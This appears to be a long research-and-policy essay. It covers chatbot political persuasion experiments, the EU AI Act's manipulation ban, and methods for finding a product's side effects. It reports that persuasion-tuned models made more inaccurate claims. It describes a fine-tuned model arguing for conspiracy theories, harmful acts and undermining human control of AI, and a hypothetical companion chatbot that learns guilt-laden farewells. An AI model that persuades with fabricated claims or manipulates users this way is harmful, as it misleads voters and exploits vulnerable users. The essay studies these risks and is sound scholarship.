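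The team, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, recruited British adults online between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, then rated it again. They could leave with full pay after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, over about nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues and produced 76,977 sets of answers from 42,357 people. The article counts each set of answers as a participant, although many people took part more than once.

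A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them by 6.1. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Each chatbot received one of eight instructions. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Chatbots given this instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points achieved with the simplest instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instruction.

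The team also tried two kinds of training. In the first, fine-tuning, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, with no detectable gain. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. The article puts the largest gain from training at 51 per cent. That probably refers to Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, whose effect rose from about 6 points to 9 according to Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint of July 2025. After training, it was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

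| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, on two Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning, on the same models | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts | +2.3 on average | −16 for GPT-4o of March 2025 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 | Up in models with uniform training, mixed in commercial ones |
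| Information about the participant | +0.4 | Not reported |

The last row suggests that tailoring arguments to each person adds little to AI's persuasiveness, contrary to a common fear. Smaller studies had already cast doubt on tailoring. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for tailored messages, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for either tailored or interactive messages. In the larger experiments, the effect of tailoring never exceeded 1 point, even when the reward model had the participant's age, politics and initial reasons. Unlike the 2025 study, however, the larger experiments found that conversations were clearly more persuasive than written messages.

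The two versions of GPT-4o illustrate how persuasiveness can itself be a side effect. The later version and GG, the sycophantic version that OpenAI restored after withdrawing its April update, both date from late March 2025 and may be the same model. Outsiders cannot see how OpenAI trained the later version. If the company was only trying to build a better assistant, it accidentally built a political persuader that was stronger and less accurate than the earlier one.

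The successful methods all led the chatbot to make more checkable factual claims in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Telling the later GPT-4o to use facts raised its count from fewer than 10 claims to more than 25. The team estimates that the number of claims explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between all the conditions. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the instructions, not the number of claims. A chatbot told to use facts may also sound more expert, which could account for some of its success.

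### Why accuracy fell

To check accuracy, the team had GPT-4o extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and had a version with web search score each one from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). If a score above 50 counts as accurate, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. Newer and larger models were not always more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the tiny Llama model. The share for the older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points lower.

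The team also estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining all the methods. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and by 26.1 points among people initially opposed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6, with 16 per cent inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

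AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a chatbot under pressure to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. Suppose a chatbot has 15 sound facts in favour of a new railway, and each claim it makes, true or false, moves the listener by 0.3 points. With ten claims, it can move the listener by 3 points using only true ones. With 25 claims, it moves the listener by 7.5 points, but it has to invent ten of them, so its accuracy falls to 60 per cent even though false claims are no more persuasive than true ones.

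Nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to compare well-documented issues with obscure ones, where a chatbot should run out of accurate facts sooner.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehood is persuasive in itself by telling one large Llama model to use fabricated information. The model became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the conditions provides better evidence. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

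False claims have no advantage over true ones, but they may still persuade people. In a later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also seemed unable to tell them apart. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

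### Persuading voters about candidates

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in real elections. Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that when the chatbots discussed policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.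 The effect was perhaps smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump.

Changes in how people said they would vote were smaller. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, Americans were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her. The increase for Trump after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot was 1.4 points. About a third of the effect on people's preferences remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

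Some chatbots in the Canadian and Polish experiments had to argue without facts or evidence, and Waldron reports that these were far less persuasive. For stated votes, however, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between chatbots with and without facts for Canada's Mark Carney or for either Polish candidate. The chatbot for Carney's Conservative rival, Pierre Poilievre, gained him 7.2 percentage points with facts and 2.5 without.

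The researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts, and most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But in all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates. Gordon Pennycook, a senior author, points out that right-leaning social media users also share more inaccurate information, and a model may learn this pattern from its training text. Rival campaigns could therefore give the same model the same instruction to stick to facts and still spread falsehoods at different rates.

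### Chatbots against expert human persuaders

Until recently, chatbots seemed about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference between the two. Three of the seven studies tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old.

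Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with increasingly skilled people. In their attitude experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text and were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
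| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

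The chatbot lost its advantage only when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Normally it replied within a second and wrote 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it tied with the coached debaters. This supports the idea that volume matters, because the researchers themselves changed how much the chatbot wrote. It also shows how much the contest depended on typing. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, and a debater who could speak aloud might do better.

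A chatbot was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate small sums of real money. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a control conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

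In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations on policy, the chatbots' effect among those who returned had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. Neither the chatbots nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but it is the longest so far for persuasion by chatbots. A campaign that relied on a single conversation would do best to hold it shortly before polling day.

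### Training that makes a model persuade unprompted

In all these experiments, someone had told the chatbot to persuade. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether training could make a model try to persuade without being told to. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, reply to simulated users who said they disbelieved a claim. The 600 claims ranged from harmless opinions about fruit juice to conspiracy theories and incitements to violence. Another model judged whether each reply tried to persuade the user of the claim.

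They first tried steering, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Patterns associated with evil, sycophantic or hallucinating behaviour did not reliably increase the model's attempts to persuade, and neither did a pattern derived from examples of persuasion.

After fine-tuning on a set of malicious answers, the model argued for conspiracy theories in 70 per cent of cases, up from 23, and for plainly harmful acts in 82 per cent, up from none. It almost stopped arguing for true claims. These results are alarming but not very surprising, since the training data were malicious.

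More troublingly, fine-tuning the original model on harmless data made it attempt harmful persuasion more often. The researchers used about 1,000 arguments for uncontroversial positions, after removing all the deceptive ones. The model's rate of attempted persuasion rose from 23 to 59 per cent for conspiracy theories, from 25 to 33 per cent for claims that would undermine human control of AI, and from zero to 4 per cent for plainly harmful acts. When one simulated user condemned kidnapping and torture, the model replied that such measures might sometimes be necessary to protect others.

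Chang and colleagues tested one small model with one set of persuasive arguments, and they measured whether the model attempted to persuade, not whether it succeeded. Even so, their finding gives a company that fine-tunes a chatbot to sell shoes a reason to check what the chatbot says about vaccines. A test for harmful manipulation that asks the model to manipulate someone would miss the problem. The reward-model method may be safer in this respect, because it picks among a model's replies without changing the model.

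### Conspiracy beliefs and the case for persuasion by information

The best-known beneficial use of persuasive chatbots is talking people out of conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in Science in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced such beliefs, and that the reduction persisted at a two-month follow-up. In a later study by Rand, Pennycook and others, which Waldron describes, the chatbot's arguments also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that the arguments persuaded people, rather than any special trust in machines.

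A 2026 study by Costello and colleagues, cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, found that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The 1999 accuracy principle would forbid even a debunking chatbot from inventing evidence.

If chatbots persuade mainly by giving information, there is a case for welcoming them. Democracies are supposed to work by argument, and citizens should be willing to change their minds when they hear evidence. Vargiu and Nai find some hope in people responding best to polite, evidence-based conversation, which politicians often don't offer them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that chatbots should be compared with the persuasion people would otherwise meet, much of which is already selective or misleading. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

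In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle points out that the democratic ideal requires reliable information about many positions. A campaign's chatbot argues for only one. As Rand has warned, it can mislead by leaving things out, even if everything it says is true.

It is also unclear whether people who hear 25 claims in ten minutes are weighing them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three explanations of why making more claims is more persuasive, but they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little weight to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases, people are responding to reasons. In the third, the chatbot would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which is closer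 to manipulation and would work equally well with arguments that nobody had time to examine.

### What accuracy would cost

There is not always a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points with no significant change in persuasion. Using the reward model lowered accuracy, but it had been trained to predict only changes of opinion, so it did not penalise false claims.

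A maker could change that by having the system check the dozen or more replies it drafts at each turn, discard any with a claim it can't support, and send the most persuasive of the rest. None of these experiments tried this, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much persuasive effect would be lost. The most persuasive conversations contained about seven inaccurate claims. If each was worth 0.3 points, deleting them all would lose about 2 of the 15.9 points. The experiment that slowed the chatbot down also suggests a modest loss, since removing two thirds of its claims reduced its effect by 4.2 points. The true loss could be smaller, because the chatbot might replace the inaccurate claims with sound ones. The loss would be largest for positions with few facts in their favour, but that is not a good reason to avoid the check.

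The check would be imperfect because automated fact-checkers make mistakes, checking takes time, and a filter for false claims doesn't catch omissions. But an estimate of 2 points affects how we judge a campaign that doesn't check. Under the doctrine of double effect, a campaign that could keep most of its influence without the falsehoods has little excuse for them. If it tries the filter and then switches it off because its results drop, the false claims have become a means of winning votes.

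Research published in 2025 reported that tuning a chatbot for persuasion tends to make it less accurate, and that telling it to be factual does not fully prevent this. Campaigns can therefore no longer call the problem unforeseeable.

### From one participant to an electorate

The experiments measured what happens when a person sits through a conversation, usually for pay. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. Outside a study, most people who receive a message from a campaign's chatbot can simply ignore it. Suppose that in an electorate of 10 million, a campaign gets 2 per cent of voters to talk to its chatbot. It changes the votes of 3 in every 100 of them, and a third of those changes last until polling day:

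10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × ⅓ = 2,000 votes

That would change the result only in a very close race. Doubling the number of people who talk to the chatbot would have the same effect as doubling its persuasiveness, and may be harder.

Reaching people may be getting easier. In December 2025, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale. By 2026, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with the public. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without a campaign having to recruit them. If those chatbots favour one political side, their makers could have more influence than any candidate, whether or not they intend to.

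The election experiments gave each participant one chatbot with one point of view, but in a real election a rival campaign could deploy an equally good one. If both reached the same number of people, the 2,000 votes would roughly cancel out, but voters would still have received false claims from both sides. At seven inaccurate claims per conversation, each campaign's chatbot would have made 1.4 million of them.

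Nobody yet knows how these chatbots would affect people's trust in information generally. The experiments measured opinions on particular issues and candidates, mostly after a single conversation. Participants rarely noticed false claims, so their trust might fall only when they found out later, and perhaps they would then trust accurate sources less too. A campaign that measures only its chatbot's effect on voters' opinions would not detect this loss of trust, which would mostly harm people outside the campaign.

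## The European ban on manipulation by objective or effect

Nobody told the chatbots in most of the persuasion experiments to state falsehoods, but in the European Union a company may be liable for a system that manipulates people even if nobody instructed it to do so. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit their vulnerabilities, "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting their behaviour, if significant harm results or is likely. It is open to dispute how far the ban covers manipulation that no human intended. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

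### What the two bans require

Article 5(1)(a) concerns how a system influences people, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns whom it influences.

| Element | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Means | "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" |
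| Distortion | "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group | The same, for a vulnerable person |
| Impaired decision | "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide differently | Not mentioned |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or "reasonably likely", to that person, someone else or a group | The same, but without mention of groups |

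A system breaks the law only if it meets every condition in a column. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that a plausible causal link must connect the technique to the distorted behaviour, and that behaviour to the harm. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and formally adopted the guidelines in July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

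The guidelines give examples of each technique. An image that flashes by too fast to notice is subliminal, background sound that makes listeners anxious is manipulative, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice is deceptive. The word "materially" excludes minor influence from the ban. As in consumer law, the authorities should normally consider the average member of the group the system affects, but they may consider particular individuals if the manipulation is personalised.

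Whether harm is significant depends on its severity and duration, the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. A bruise is too minor, but an injury, a suicide attempt or a serious financial loss could qualify. The main types of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a changed vote is not among them. The ban may therefore not cover most of the political chatbots in the experiments, even if they make many false claims. Under the guidelines, however, wider harm to society can compound harm to individuals.

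The vulnerabilities in point (b) include those of children, older people, disabled people and people in extreme poverty. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely. A system that exploits lonely adults could still violate point (a).

### "Purposefully" and "effect"

Point (a) seems to contradict itself, since it requires techniques to be "purposefully" manipulative but also treats an effect as enough. One way to reconcile the two is to read "purposefully" as describing the technique, and "objective" and "effect" as describing what the technique does to people's behaviour. For example, if a shop designs its sales chatbot to make customers panic, the technique is purposeful, but a customer's decision to take out a ruinous loan may be only an effect. This reading gives every word a function, but it leaves open whose purpose counts.

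Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, can be used to argue either that intention matters or that it doesn't. In the text published by Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks digital regulation, the recital repeats that either an objective or an effect is enough, and explains that a provider or deployer (roughly, the company that supplies a system and the one that uses it) need not intend significant harm. But it adds that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. This caveat suggests that intention has some relevance.

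The European Commission resolves the conflict by defining "purposefully" largely without reference to anyone's state of mind. Purposefully manipulative techniques are those that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence behaviour in a way that undermines people's autonomy. The ban therefore covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", and even the "objective" of distorting behaviour can be the system's own. A system may learn to manipulate people from its training data, or because manipulation leads to better ratings, as in the experiments with simulated therapy users.

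A court could apply the ban without deciding whether a chatbot wants anything. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) warns that words borrowed from psychology lead regulators to treat an AI agent's behaviour as evidence of human-like inner states. To avoid this, a court could ask only whether training made a technique more common because it worked on people.

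Under the guidelines, "merely incidental" manipulation falls outside the ban as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The guidelines make a similar allowance for chatbots that occasionally state falsehoods, particularly when the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and the system isn't being used in a sensitive area such as health or elections.

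When judging whether harm was reasonably likely, authorities should also ask whether the provider could have foreseen it and what it did to prevent it. For example, if a well-being chatbot urges people to exercise without rest or water, and some users could be expected to obey and suffer heart attacks, the ban applies even though the provider wanted them to be healthy. Under this reading, the ban covers harm the provider could have foreseen as well as harm it foresaw or intended, much like the American negligence cases over Instagram and YouTube.

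### How lawyers read the ban

Law firms have stressed different parts of the same guidelines. DLA Piper (2025) tells clients that it is enough for the system to deploy the techniques, even if no human intended to deceive. Freshfields emphasises that merely incidental manipulation may escape the ban under certain conditions.

The strictest reading would require the provider or deployer to intend significant harm, but the recital and the guidelines reject it. A more moderate reading would require only that some human chose the manipulative technique, whether or not they wanted to hurt anyone. There are good arguments for this reading. "Purposefully" normally refers to somebody's purpose. The guidelines say that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because the bans carry the Act's highest fines. In discussing products that keep children hooked, the guidelines also distinguish "deliberate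 addictive and exploitative design features" from legitimate attempts to keep users engaged.

However, requiring human choice would greatly narrow the role of the word "effect". It would also exempt manipulation that a system learned from data, which is how a modern chatbot is most likely to acquire it. The Commission's reading therefore seems to serve the Act's purpose better, but it interprets "purposefully" very broadly, and a court could reasonably reject it.

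### A chatbot that learns to make people feel guilty

Suppose a company offers adults a companion chatbot called Fern, and training rewards it for how long people talk and whether they return the next day. Nobody writes its replies. After a few rounds of training, Fern begins to answer "goodnight" by saying that it had hoped for a longer talk and will now be alone until morning. Most of its million users stay about four minutes longer. But 2,000, many of them lonely, regularly stay up until three in the morning, and some stop seeing their friends.

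The farewells are manipulative because they use guilt to keep people from leaving. They are also deceptive, since the program does nothing between messages and is not waiting for anyone. Four extra minutes is a minor influence and causes no significant harm. For the 2,000, the distortion could be material and the harm significant, especially if it lasts for months. In the Commission's examples, the ban covers a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with risks such as suicidal behaviour, but not one that is appealing and engaging without creating unhealthy attachment.

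If significant harm is reasonably likely, the verdict depends on what the company did:

| What the company did | If a human must choose the technique | Under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Told its engineers to make users feel guilty about leaving | Banned | Banned |
| Discovered the farewells and kept them because they raised use | Probably banned | Banned |
| Never checked what Fern had learned | Not banned | Probably banned |
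| Tested carefully, missed the farewells, and removed them after the first complaints | Not banned | Probably not banned |

The two readings differ clearly only in the third row, about the company that never checked. Training made Fern's farewells more common because they kept people talking, which earned the reward. They were therefore not accidental, as a date invented by a chatbot might be, though the company's lawyers might call them incidental because nobody asked for them. If the company retrained Fern without rewarding long conversations and the farewells disappeared, that would be good evidence that they were not incidental.

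If the ban required an intention to cause significant harm, even the company in the first row might escape it by saying that it meant to lengthen conversations, not to keep users awake. Every case would then raise the philosophers' problem of closeness.

The company might also argue that its worst-affected users were already depressed. The guidelines exclude harm caused by outside factors that a provider could not foresee or control, such as depression caused by events in someone's personal life. The argument is persuasive if a bereavement made the user ill and Fern played no part, but less so if Fern made an existing depression worse, because the company, like Meta, could be sure that some of its users were depressed.

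For a 16-year-old user, point (b) would apply, and the company would have a weaker defence. Point (b) omits the word "purposefully" and does not require proof that the child's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The guidelines define "exploits", which may suggest a deliberate act, as "objectively making use of" a vulnerability in a harmful way. Under the guidelines, a company's knowledge also matters. In their example, a system that is accidentally biased against poor people does not automatically exploit them, but a provider does exploit them if it knows about unlawful discrimination and the significant harm likely to follow, and does not correct it. The Commission thus treats this foreseen but unintended side effect as exploitation.

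### What a law gains and risks by dropping intent

The most obvious gain from covering effects is that manipulation becomes easier to prove. An investigator would need internal messages to show what somebody at Fern's company intended, and there may be none if the system learned the technique by itself. But the investigator can show that Fern makes people feel guilty by saying goodnight to it a hundred times and recording its replies. Evidence of harm is harder to get, but a rule based on intent would also require it.

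Dropping intent also gives companies a reason to look for manipulation. Suppose a company has a turnover of €500 million, so that both limits on the fine come to €35 million. Testing a new version costs €0.1 million. There is a 10 per cent chance that the version is harmfully manipulative, in which case fixing it costs another €2 million. If q is the chance that regulators catch an untested harmful version and impose the maximum fine, the company's expected costs, in millions of euros, are

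With testing: 0.1 + (0.1 × 2) = 0.3

Without testing: 0.1 × q × 35 = 3.5q

The two costs are equal when q is about 0.086, so testing is cheaper if regulators catch more than about one harmful version in twelve. If the rule required human intent, the company that never tested would pay nothing, however many harmful versions regulators caught. The example assumes that the test always works and that a company that fixes the problem avoids the fine. The second assumption matters more, because if companies were liable for every harmful effect despite any precautions, a test report could become evidence against them, and some might prefer not to write one.

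The main risk is that the law will prohibit legitimate persuasion. Every persuasive system aims to change behaviour, so an effect on behaviour cannot by itself distinguish a good system from a bad one. The ban has to rely on the words "manipulative", "deceptive" and "significant harm", which the Act doesn't define. The European Commission says that lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and respects people's choices. Advertising is not manipulative in itself. A language course that uses subliminal techniques is acceptable if learners know about them and freely consent. A chatbot that uses them to help people stop smoking is also acceptable, because the benefit to health outweighs the temporary discomfort.

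Some of these marks of lawful persuasion are less reliable than they look. According to the guidelines, labelling a chatbot as an AI reduces the risk of deception. But Krook's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) cites evidence that such labels can deepen users' trust, and argues that people may form close attachments to a chatbot even when they know it is a program. This could apply to Fern, whose users all know that it is one.

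Accuracy does not rule out manipulation either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that the more accurate a model seems, the less its users may question it, and that European rules deal poorly with subtler problems such as flattery and one-sidedness. The Court of Justice has recognised part of this in consumer law, holding that accurate information can still mislead people if a trader presents it in a distorting way. But if true statements can be manipulative, a company finds it harder to know in advance what it may say.

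The ban may also miss too much. Krook thinks the Act is unlikely to prevent the harm a chatbot does over months or years of conversations that each seem insignificant. The guidelines partly meet this objection because they tell authorities to consider cumulative effects and note that psychological harm can build up unnoticed. An authority would still have to link a user's decline to the chatbot rather than to other events in the user's life.

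### Foreseeability in the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 in July 2026, one on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent and one on those that produce child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December. The regulation left the manipulation bans unchanged, but dealt with intent much more clearly in the new ones.

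A provider breaks the new rules if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks them if the system's design or training makes this "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of producing the material. The difference makes sense because a provider can test and change a system, while a deployer that produces a forbidden image by accident may have had no way to foresee it.

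Supporters of the Commission's reading can say that the amendment spells out an approach the guidelines had already taken to manipulation. Opponents can reply that legislators evidently know how to make companies liable for foreseeable outcomes, but chose not to rewrite point (a).

The new wording would fit Fern's case well, because guilt-laden farewells are a foreseeable result of rewarding long conversations and a tester can reproduce them. But manipulative sentences are harder to recognise than forbidden images, so the wording would leave more room for argument if legislators extended it to manipulation.

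### The duty to look for harmful effects

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids much of this argument because it requires the largest platforms and search engines to look for harm before anyone accuses them of causing it. Under Articles 34 and 35, they must assess and reduce the systemic risks from the design and functioning of their services, including actual or foreseeable negative effects, intended or not. The assessment must cover their recommendation algorithms and advertising.

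This duty would have suited Facebook's 2018 ranking change better than a ban on manipulation. An authority would have struggled to show that giving a comment a weight of 30 points was a manipulative technique, or to trace significant harm to it. It could much more easily have asked what the company's researchers had found and what the company had done about it. Article 25 of the same law does contain an outright ban on interfaces that mislead or coerce users. The Commission also regards these "dark patterns" as examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques under the AI Act when they are likely to cause significant harm.

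The Digital Services Act's duty to assess systemic risks would not apply to Fern if it were a small company's separate app. If a very large social network built Fern into its service, the network would have to include it in its risk assessment. Under the July 2026 amendment, the Commission starts with those assessments and the accompanying audits when it checks whether such a system complies with the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate and impose fines afterwards.

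Under the amendment's preamble, the authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This may encourage a platform to write a frank risk assessment, since admitting that its chatbot makes lonely people feel guilty would not automatically supply the evidence for a fine under the AI Act. But it could also mean that the Commission already knows about the farewells and has to establish the same facts again before it can act under Article 5.

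## How to look for side effects before and after release

A company with a legal duty to assess its risks still has to find them. A team can apply some methods in an afternoon, before anyone has built the product, while others require months of data from thousands of users.

Suppose a company offers a savings chatbot to people who are paying off a loan. The chatbot monitors their bank transactions and persuades them to put money aside. Of its 100,000 users, 60 per cent save £20 a month more than they otherwise would, a total of £1.2 million a month. But the share who miss a loan payment each month rises from 5 to 8 per cent, because they put aside some of the money they needed for the loan. Each missed payment costs £150 in charges and interest, so the 3,000 extra missed payments cost £450,000 a month.

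### Why the net sum does not settle the matter

Subtracting one figure from the other leaves a gain of £750,000 a month, but whether the total is positive depends on what the company counts as a benefit. This calculation counts £20 saved as £20 gained, although the money already belonged to the user, while the £150 is really lost. If the company counted only the interest on the savings, at 4 per cent a year, one month's £1.2 million would earn £48,000 over the following year, and the chatbot would do far more harm than good. Savings also protect people against emergencies, which is worth something but hard to price.

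The total also doesn't show that three thousand people lose £150 each, and some end up with a worse credit record, so that others can save £20. As with the language app, even a large surplus doesn't justify the harm if the company could get nearly all the benefit with less of it.

### Listing who gains and who loses

Fogg proposed stakeholder analysis as a simple way to reveal such differences. As Anderson summarises it in *Towards an Ethics of Persuasion*, the team lists everyone involved with the technology, then what each of them stands to gain and lose. It works out who has the most to gain and who has the most to lose, and judges the design by the inequities between them. Fogg also advises the team to acknowledge the values and assumptions it brings to the analysis.

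Everyday Ethics' *Stakeholder Analysis*, which follows a book by Friedman and Hendry, extends the list to indirect stakeholders, people whom a technology affects although they don't use it. For the savings chatbot, the result might look like this:

| Stakeholder | May gain | May lose |
|---|---|---|
| Users with steady pay | Savings | Some spending they would have enjoyed |
| Users with irregular pay | Savings, in a good month | Loan charges, their credit record |
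| The company | Subscriptions | Its reputation |
| The lenders | Late-payment charges | Loans that go bad |
| Users' partners and children | A household with a reserve | Money for the household's bills |

The exercise can expose a side effect that benefits the company. Anderson once worked on a health insurer's website. The insurer paid for better sales pages but left the claims pages hard to use, knowing that frustrated customers would often give up on being reimbursed. A table with "fewer claims to pay" in one column and "unpaid medical bills" in the other would have made this side effect hard to overlook.

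However, the results depend on which rows the team chooses. A team whose members all draw a monthly salary might write a single row for "users", and the worst inequity would not appear in the table. The method also does not estimate probabilities or determine how much inequity is too much.

### What a product encourages people to do

Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, looks for side effects in what people do once they have a product. Verbeek borrows Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour's idea that products have "scripts", which encourage some actions and discourage others. A speed bump makes drivers slow down because it could damage their shock absorbers. Products also change what people notice. An infrared camera shows whether a tree is healthy, but hides most of what the naked eye would see.

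In a mediation analysis, designers start by describing the product and the setting in which people will use it. They then work out which actions the product will encourage or discourage, and what it will make more or less visible. The resulting predictions can include behaviour that nobody planned. For example, a cook who buys a microwave oven to make quick meals may end up regularly eating ready meals alone. The savings chatbot draws attention to a growing balance and away from bills. It encourages people to move money on payday and discourages them from leaving any in the current account. The designers can therefore predict before release that a user whose loan payment falls three weeks after payday may not have enough in that account to cover it.

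Verbeek argues that designers must answer for such effects even when these have nothing to do with the product's purpose. Ethics is about how to act, and products help to determine how people act whether or not their designers intended it, so designers can't avoid influencing people. A revolving door, for instance, does its job of letting people into a building and keeping the draught out, but it also keeps out people in wheelchairs. On Verbeek's view, its designer should also have asked who would be unable to get in. In *Technology, Wellbeing, and Freedom*, Dorrestijn and Verbeek (2013) draw a similar duty from the 1999 framework, which is that designers need to take all of a persuasive technology's outcomes into account, including the unintended ones.

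The argument better supports a duty to look for side effects than blame for all of them. Verbeek accepts that users also shape what a product does. The telephone began as equipment for people who were hard of hearing, and its inventors could have studied that use for years without predicting that friends would keep in touch by phone over long distances.

### Whether the user can answer back

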